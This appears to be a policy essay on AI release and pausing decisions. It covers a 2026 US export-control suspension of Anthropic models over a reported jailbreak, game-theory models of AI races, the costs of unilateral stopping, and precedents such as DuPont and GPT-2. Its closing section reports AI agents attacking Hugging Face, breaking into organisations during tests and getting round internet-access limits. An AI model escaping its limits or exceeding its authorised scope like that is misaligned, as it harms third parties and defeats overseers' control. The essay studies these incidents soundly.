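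Ellsberg's leak and Austin's release of rabbits were both irreversible. The historical record doesn't show which of the two men an AI company resembles, but it suggests that a company should consider how the damage would spread. Published weights spread as people copy them, just as Austin's rabbits spread by breeding. A model on the company's own servers is easier to recall, as Anthropic found in June.

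### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

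The order was an export control, a rule about sending sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws that cover civilian technology an enemy's military could use for intelligence work. He didn't say why these two models needed the restriction.

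The government said separately that it acted because a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards), and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, the government acted partly because it had stopped trusting the company.

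Anthropic thought the finding trivial. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. One flaw came with code showing how to exploit it, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Anthropic warned that if the government applied this standard to all companies, it would essentially stop them from releasing new models.

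The models returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

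By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. It made four further commitments:

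- Before a broad release, the government would get early access to any model that materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.
- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

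Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and neither side published a list of conditions for lifting the ban. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed to satisfy the department, especially about foreign users, who were the order's only legal basis. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

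If Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a weakness that added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it. The episode looks like a case of the veto problem, in which one worrying report and one suspicious official were enough to stop a release. It also shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, which somewhat weakens the case for requiring agreement in advance.

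Export controls were a poor way to restrict these models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls cover things that cross a border, while the models' weights stay in the United States and foreigners use the models through cloud services. It isn't settled what counts as an export in that case. The ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders in allied countries. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese developers time to catch up.

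### Leaving the limits to competition and the law

Some powerful people think no agreement on release or pace is necessary. In September 2026, President Trump urged companies to keep developing AI so that the United States would stay ahead of China, and said the industry already had enough regulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This is the closest any of them came to saying that companies should not slow down at all. But three months earlier, in the same month as the Fable order, his White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

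David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers and used to run AI policy at the White House, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" when they called for a slower pace. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) prints his post of 13 September, in which he says that OpenAI and Anthropic together set the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. He objects to their asking in return for relief from competition law and a system of government approval. The next day he told CBS, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He opposes a general pause because he expects China to race ahead during one, but he does not object to a company holding back its own model.

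Sacks relies on two pressures to make companies careful. Customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, and a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack may have to pay for the harm. The European Union has gone further than the United States on liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

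These pressures work reasonably well for ordinary failures. A coding assistant that deletes customers' files will lose customers, and some of them may sue. The pressures work much less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $900 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $50 billion, but shareholders can expect to lose at most $9 billion, and they may gain more than that by releasing early. Courts may also blame the criminal who used the model instead of the company that made it. Pressure from customers doesn't help much either, since a model that is excellent at hacking may be reliable and pleasant for everyone who pays for it.

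Mark Zuckerberg's position is less clear. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, but Meta doesn't claim that companies should always proceed. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* includes a post by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who wrote that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta gets closer to the frontier. Meta would then slow down when its own models weren't trustworthy enough, whatever its rivals were doing. That leaves each company to judge its own releases, which is the situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises.

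### Between releasing and waiting

A company can release a capability gradually. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, and Anthropic has since made it a standing arrangement for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work and get versions of its best models with fewer blocks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each stage gives the company a chance to stop before more people have the capability. The company has to decide beforehand what would make it stop, or the stages only slow down a release it has already settled on.

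Outside testing reduces the chance that a company misjudges its own model. In the example of the five firms, if tests caught half of all wrong judgments, each firm's chance of error would fall from 10% to 5%, and the chance of at least one wrong release would fall from 41% to about 23%. If all five used the same tester, they would share its blind spots, so it helps to have several. Even several testers will miss things. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and officials were acting on a new bypass within three days of the launch.

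Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before a company or government should act. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. A narrow agreement like this is much easier to reach than one on whether to release a model, and it would make that decision less arbitrary.

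Giving governments notice with a deadline can address the veto problem. The developer in the example could give its own government and a few others the model, its safeguards and the test results sixty days before release. It would go ahead if none of them raised a specific danger, and it would publish its answer to any that did. Meanwhile, it could let defenders start fixing their software. Officials who only wanted to delay would have to explain themselves, and a company that released the model despite a well-founded warning would struggle to claim later that it hadn't known. The company would still make the final decision, unless the law let a government block the release, as Anthropic has proposed.

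None of these measures can bring back a model once its weights are public. A company should therefore seek much wider agreement before publishing the weights of a model that is dangerously good at hacking than it would if it kept the model on its own servers.

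## What a firm and a state stand to lose by stopping first

A company that withholds a finished model can still release it next year, but one that stops training loses months of development it can't recover. It also has to stop before it knows what its rivals will do. People who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about whether to take that risk.

### How likely rivals would have to be to follow

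Let R be the chance of catastrophe if every frontier developer continues, S the chance if only this company stops, and Z the chance if all of them stop. Let q be the chance that the others follow once the company has stopped. The company would also lose sales and perhaps staff by stopping. Let c be that loss measured in percentage points of risk, so that if c is 2, the company considers the loss as bad as a rise of two percentage points in the chance of catastrophe.

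If the company continues, the risk is R. If it stops, the risk is Z with probability q and S otherwise, and it pays c either way. The expected total is:

qZ + (1 − q)S + c

Stopping is better if this total is smaller than R. As long as S is larger than Z, that means:

q > (S − R + c) / (S − Z)

The top of the fraction is the harm from stopping alone. The bottom is how much the risk falls if the others join in.

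The table uses invented figures, with R at 10% and Z at 3%. In the first row, stopping alone adds one point of risk, and the others would remove eight by joining, so the company should stop if it thinks the chance that they will join is more than one in eight.

| Situation | S | c | Stopping first is better if q is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company is somewhat more careful than its rivals | 11% | 0 | 12.5% |
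| The company is much more careful than its rivals | 14% | 0 | 36% |
| It pauses only for a limited time | 10.3% | 0 | 4% |
| It is somewhat more careful, and stopping costs it a lot | 11% | 2 points | 37.5% |
| Stopping alone lowers the risk | 9% | 0 | Any value, even zero |

Alexander's argument for staying near the front puts S well above R and q low. Zvi thinks the fallback is weaker, so for him S is closer to R. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, S and R are almost equal, and a small chance of persuading the others would justify stopping. In the earlier example of five companies that each add a separate 2% risk, R is 9.6% and S is 7.8%, so stopping is better whatever the others do, unless the company's loss from stopping outweighs a 1.8-point reduction in risk.

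In these examples, raising S from 9% to 14% raises the threshold from zero to more than a third, and nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe to within a few points. The formula therefore can't settle the argument, but it does show that two people who agree on R and on the chance that rivals follow can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about S.

The 4% threshold for a time-limited pause also depends on the generous assumption that a short pause becomes lasting restraint once others join, because it uses the same Z as the other rows. If everybody went back to work after six weeks, Z might be 9.5%, and the threshold would rise to 37.5%. A short pause is a low-risk way to start a long one, but it achieves little if the others join only for its original length.

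### What the formula leaves out

Rivals might stop even if this company doesn't, perhaps because of a new law or a frightening accident. If there is a 20% chance of that, continuing carries a risk of 8.6%, not 10%. With S at 11% and no cost, the company could then justify stopping first only if it thought doing so raised the chance of a general stop from 20% to at least 30%.

The formula also treats the rivals as a single actor, though some might follow and others might not. Those that refuse are probably the least careful, so the risk after a failed attempt could be higher than the rivals' average behaviour would suggest. The calculation also allows the company only one decision, whereas a real company could stop, watch for a month and change its mind.

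People also mean different things by catastrophe. A company may mainly fear losing control of its model, while its government mainly fears that a hostile state will have a better one. They would therefore give different values of S for the same decision. Someone who thinks building a dangerous model is wrong in itself will object that the formula treats a catastrophe the company causes the same as one it fails to prevent.

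### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent. In the stag hunt, the classic assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry. But half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who is sure the other will hunt the stag has no reason to chase hares.

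Two AI companies could be in either position. We keep the invented figures of R at 10%, Z at 3%, S at 11% and c at 2 points, and suppose that a company also gains by winning the market if it continues while its rival stops. Unlike in the formula, a company here loses c only if it stops alone, because neither loses customers to the other when both stop. The table shows one company's total loss in points, so a lower number is better.

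| What the company does | Rival stops | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 3 | 13 |
| Continues, if winning the market is worth 2 points to it | 9 | 10 |
| Continues, if winning the market is worth 9 points to it | 2 | 10 |

If winning is worth 2 points, the company prefers to stop when its rival stops and to continue when its rival continues, as in the stag hunt. If winning is worth 9 points, it does better by continuing whatever its rival does, and two such companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The switch happens when winning is worth 8 points, which is S minus Z.

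A company that believed these risk figures would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma only if it would accept an extra 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk to win the market. Few managers would admit to that, and probably few would want it. But for a company that thinks all the risks are a hundred times smaller, the threshold would be only 0.08 percentage points, and an ordinary commercial prize could easily justify that risk. The worried companies may well be in a stag hunt with each other, while the least worried one would race whatever they did. In that case, reassurance works among the worried companies, but it would take a law to restrain the least worried one.

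In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Martin says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That worry fits the stag hunt better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a company assured of its rival's restraint would still do best to take advantage of it.

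### Two theoretical models

Game theorists' results about AI races depend on simple assumptions, and nobody has tested the results against how real developers behave. They are useful mainly for showing which assumptions make S larger or smaller than R.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter much more than cutting corners.

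The teams also have a level of enmity, e. If e is zero, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI first. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ / (en), or zero if μ is at least en

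They derive longer formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know every team's skill. The results below use μ = 4 in all three formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Four teams, e = 1 | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

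Removing one of the five teams lowers the risk in every column. If a company's stopping amounts to removing one team, S is below R, and the company should stop unless the cost is too high. (There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a team so skilled that it has no need to cut corners.)

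But Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the teams care equally about safety, so their model leaves out the main reason to think that S exceeds R, which is that the company that stops is the careful one. Someone who accepts that reason would have to add it to the model before drawing any conclusion about Anthropic.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A leader has a reason to cut corners on safety if it can see a rival just behind, and may not bother otherwise. But the information in their model is about skill, so the result need not count against embedded evaluators who confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises without revealing how good its next AI system is. The teams in the model never have that kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement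 needs.

Trust is at the centre of the other model. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three then at OpenAI, ask when two companies would both choose to develop AI responsibly. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else, which asks much less of a company than stopping. If p is the chance that the other company cooperates, cooperating is rational when:

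pA + (1 − p)B > pC + (1 − p)D

Here A is the value to a company if both cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and D if neither cooperates. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate (high trust).
- Both gain more if they cooperate (shared upside).
- A company loses less if it cooperates alone (low exposure).
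- A company gains less by taking advantage (low advantage).
- Both do worse if neither cooperates (shared downside).

With the costs in the two-company table, a company that values winning at 2 points should stop if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If it values winning at 9 points, it should not stop even if it is certain its rival will, unless the payoffs change. Askell and colleagues note that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse.

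Repetition can turn the harder game into something like the easier one, because a company that cheats this year may suffer for it next year. Repetition helps less if AI improves so fast that one company could get permanently ahead in a single step. Askell and colleagues warn that this would be closer to a game played once. Sanctions can also help. They write that the US nuclear industry's self-regulating body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can punish plant operators.

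The developers of late 2026 meet the last of the five conditions best. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. So each company has a selfish interest in the others' safety. Low exposure and low advantage are harder to find, since competition is very close and Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation more difficult.

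### How long a lead lasts

*The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of overall capability for about a year after March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. The lead changed 17 times between early 2024 and mid-2026, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median time in the lead as about seven weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay was therefore almost as long as a typical model's stay in first place, but it probably hurt the company less than that comparison suggests. If the lead changes hands so often, companies regularly lose it and regain it with their next release. A company can also replace its own leading model, so it may stay in front longer than any one model does. And the index only includes models that Epoch can test, so it provides little information about what each company has in training.

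A rival can benefit from a delay just by continuing at its usual pace. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The last reportedly ranked first on an index of coding agents. If Google keeps up that rate, a company that stops for a year will fall far behind.

Stopping can achieve only so much, because other developers' models are not far behind. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If the developer in the running example stopped now, anyone could probably download a model about as capable as its present one within a few months. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, which is close to Amodei's estimate. These averages cover many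 skills, and a particular one, such as breaking into networks, could spread faster or slower.

### What stopping would cost the company

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47% on the quarter before, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a training run doesn't stop those sales, and most of the cost comes later, when the next model is late. If the company would otherwise have kept growing at the same rate, and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue in the following quarter would be about $21 billion instead of $25 billion. The actual loss is probably smaller, because existing models and new computing capacity also bring in customers.

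Anthropic can afford $4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the prospectus, Zvi finds that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed. The prospectus shows a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, but he explains that this came mostly from accounting for notes that rose in value along with the company, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used.

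A year-long stop would be different, because Anthropic has promised to pay for a great deal of computing power whether or not customers want it. Zvi puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and its agreements with SpaceXAI come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. The SpaceXAI payments alone would take up more than half of the third quarter's revenue.

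Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and they can use less at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. During a stop, the company could use idle training chips to serve customers, but only if enough customers stayed. OpenAI has been cutting the prices of its cheaper models and told investors it might cut them again, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The loss from stopping, c, therefore grows faster than the length of the stop. A six-week stop costs a few billion dollars, while Anthropic could lose its independence if it stopped for a year or two.

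Continuing can also be expensive, so c should be net of the losses a company avoids by stopping. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months, and the affair cost Boeing about $20 billion. An AI company that expected its next model to cause an accident on that scale might save money by waiting.

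### Whose losses should count

All these losses fall on the company, and they look very different from the public's point of view. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year. Suppose its managers considered losing a year's revenue as bad as a 2-percentage-point increase in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone alive. Two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths, so they would be valuing each life at about $420.

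US government agencies typically value a life saved at more than $10 million when they evaluate a safety rule. At that value, a year of Anthropic's revenue is worth about 7,000 lives, which is equivalent to less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk that everyone dies. Lost sales matter more if the feared catastrophe is smaller. For an accident that would kill a million people, the same revenue is equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of risk.

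A company that fears extinction and says it puts the public first can't use lost revenue as a reason to continue. It needs to show that the risk would be higher if it stopped. Revenue can support that claim indirectly, since it pays for safety research and for the models the researchers study. But then the company should be able to say how much of the money goes to that work and why nobody else would do it.

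### Investors and staff

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave many more people a say in how it weighs its own losses. It sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and The Paypers puts the stake of Amodei and his six co-founders at about 10%, or roughly $150 billion at that price. As Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but the rest of pacing has to cover the industry. In his reading, AI that improves AI is also the core of the business plan, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A long unilateral stop would depart from the plan its new shareholders invested in.

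Share prices have given mixed evidence about how investors would react to a slowdown. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in September in the days after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, and he regards the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down. But Anthropic's shares rose when its delay made headlines. Investors may worry more about a slowdown of the whole industry than about one company's six-week delay. Neither movement may have had much to do with safety, since Anthropic's shares were already volatile. Within a week of listing, they had traded as high as $115 and, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, as low as about $74.

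A company that stopped could also lose people. Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to keep key staff as a risk, according to KSAT. Researchers who want to train frontier models could go to a rival and take what they know with them, which would raise S as well as c. The listing may make this easier, because The Paypers expects it to turn thousands of current and former employees into millionaires on paper, and rich people can afford to leave. But the best-known people who left in 2026 thought the work was going too fast, so a pause might keep some researchers who would otherwise have quit. There is no good evidence on which group is larger.

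### How a government's incentives differ

A government thinking of stopping its own developers faces the same calculation as a company, except that its developers would take longer to replace. If one American company stops, another usually catches up in weeks or months, because its rivals sell much the same thing. Nearly all the leading developers work in the United States, so if it stopped all of them, the best model in the world wouldn't improve until a Chinese developer caught up, which would take about seven months by Epoch AI's average.

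The US government can also slow its rivals by restricting exports of advanced chips. According to thezvi, Amodei asks Congress for three bills on chip controls in his November essay. In the invented figures, a government that used such controls to keep S at 10.3% instead of 11% would cut the threshold from 12.5% to 4%. No company can forbid the sale of chips to a competitor. Anthropic's competitors may be better placed to restrict its supply, since it buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell their own AI models.

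Control of territory has limits. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so a crisis there could cut off supplies to both the government and its companies. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that AI companies could generally relocate easily, and that strict national rules might just move development abroad. This is probably less true of a company tied to data centres worth tens of billions of dollars, though researchers can still move.

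Stopping alone looks worse to a state than to a firm because of security. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity between American developers is fairly low. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all bought shares in Anthropic's private placement and would profit from its success. The United States and China have no such stake in each other's lead, and each has to consider what the other's army or hackers might do with a better model. President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. If a government thinks a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI, it will put S far above R and will need good reason to expect China to follow before stopping.

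However, a state can survive stopping alone more easily than a company can. If a company does this, its customers can leave within days, and it still has to repay its creditors. A country that falls behind keeps its population, tax revenue and armed forces, and it can pay to restart the work. A government can therefore wait longer for others to respond than a company with a four-month lead can. The exception is when a rival's lead is large enough to decide a war, because the state would then lose far more than any company could.

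Governments answer to voters, who sometimes want restraint when investors don't. Before Anthropic's listing, investors were nervous that Democrats would crack down on the AI boom after the midterm elections, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). But voters also care about jobs and savings. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, and a government that halted it might cause a recession. The officials who ordered the halt would have to justify the recession at the next election without being able to prove they had prevented a catastrophe.

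A company that stops first also risks being penalised by its own government. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa trouble for its staff. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in some offensive operations. Officials who want to stay ahead of China could treat a long pause the same way and give the company's contracts to a rival that kept going.

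## Whether rivals have followed companies that held back

A company that holds back first is betting that its rivals will follow. Companies have made similar bets in AI and elsewhere. A rival that later holds back may be copying the first company, or it may be reacting to the same accident, protest or law, so the order in which they acted isn't enough to show that one followed the other.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

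In the 1970s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but in newspaper advertisements in 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

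This promise required nothing of DuPont until DuPont itself decided that the evidence was good enough. The company spent several years looking for substitutes, then largely shelved the work around 1980, when it expected little new regulation and thought customers wouldn't pay several times as much for a safer gas. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and DuPont helped lead an industry group that opposed further restrictions.

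British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont told its customers that it now supported international limits on CFCs. It also had a commercial reason to support them. An environmental group had sued the US government for failing to tighten its rules, so American producers faced the prospect of national limits, whereas international limits would also bind European competitors such as ICI.

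Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by about 1999. DuPont still resisted deeper cuts. Three senators asked the company to honour its 1975 promise, and in early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would phase out CFCs altogether.

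DuPont therefore waited for limits on the whole industry before it accepted any real loss, and only then went further than the treaty required. Even in 1988 it kept its plants open, planning to cut production over about a decade as substitutes became available. Other large producers soon accepted a phase-out as well, and in June 1990 governments amended the treaty to require one by 2000. DuPont probably contributed to this, because smaller producers could hardly call a phase-out impossible once the largest had agreed to one. But every producer and government had seen the same NASA findings, and the treaty had already given them all reason to expect a shrinking market.

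DuPont's substitutes may also have made restraint profitable. In "There's Money in the Air" (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont came to see regulation as a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while the replacements would be more expensive and harder to produce, which suited a company with large research laboratories. DuPont couldn't have created a market for the replacements by stopping alone, because its customers would have bought CFCs from someone else. Profit was probably only part of the explanation, because DuPont had no finished replacement for most uses in 1986 and ICI was working on the same chemicals.

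An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if it had a safer way to build models, but customers would pay for those models only once the law had banned the more dangerous way. It would also have to be able to afford the change. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas a company like Anthropic earns most of its money from its models.

### Earlier restraint by AI companies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay did it little harm apart from mockery by researchers who thought it was seeking publicity.

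Others caught up within a few months. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica as large as the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. But OpenAI persuaded some people to hold back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Researchers in Seattle who built Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, at first gave its largest version only to researchers who applied for it.

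OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020, and most large developers later stopped publishing the weights of their best models. By then they were selling access to those models, so they had a good commercial reason to keep the weights private, whatever they thought about safety.

Three companies gave up some sales of facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its Rekognition software, and on 11 June Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

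Given the timing, IBM's announcement may well have hurried Amazon and Microsoft, but all three faced the same protests, and campaigners had been pressing Amazon and Microsoft about facial recognition since 2018. Microsoft said it wasn't selling to US police departments anyway, so its promise changed little in practice. None of the three depended on facial recognition sales. The companies that did, such as Clearview AI and NEC, carried on, and police forces could buy from them instead.

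Amazon had hoped a year would give Congress time to pass a law. Congress didn't pass one, and in 2021 Amazon extended its halt indefinitely. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had taken a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, which included matching faces for the police and immigration service. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which was limited to "general-purpose" software.

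In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles.

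Google's rivals did not follow its example. Jeff Bezos said within days that Amazon would keep working with the military, and Microsoft made a similar statement. Microsoft won the cloud contract in 2019, although the Pentagon later cancelled it after a legal dispute. Palantir reportedly took over work on Maven. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google followed its rivals in February 2025, when it dropped its weapons pledge after nearly seven years, citing global competition over AI.

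In 2026, Anthropic insisted on restrictions when it supplied Claude to the US military, and OpenAI replaced it on classified networks, according to TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Altman says that OpenAI works under the same two principles, which forbid domestic mass surveillance and leave decisions to use force to humans. If so, Anthropic lost the business but may have helped set the terms that OpenAI accepted. Critics expect OpenAI to apply those terms less strictly, and outsiders can't see how it applies them on a classified network.

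### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported holding something back between August and the end of September. The accounts come mainly from the companies themselves, including OpenAI's post "Path to Astra" and Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts".

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
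| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests |
| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model | Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns |
| Late September | OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had got round the limits on its internet access |
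| Late September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Incidents forced most of these pauses. OpenAI had to find out how its agents had escaped, and carrying on before it knew would have risked another attack. Airlines ground their planes after an unexplained crash for much the same reason, whether or not their competitors do. Such pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would give up part of its lead to persuade its rivals to stop.

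The GPT-6.1 decision was closer to restraint chosen in advance, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the clearest example, since Amodei says no incident or suspected incident led to it. Meta's delay is harder to classify, because a safety concern could mean a failed test or something much worse, and because Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting the industry didn't need to slow down together.

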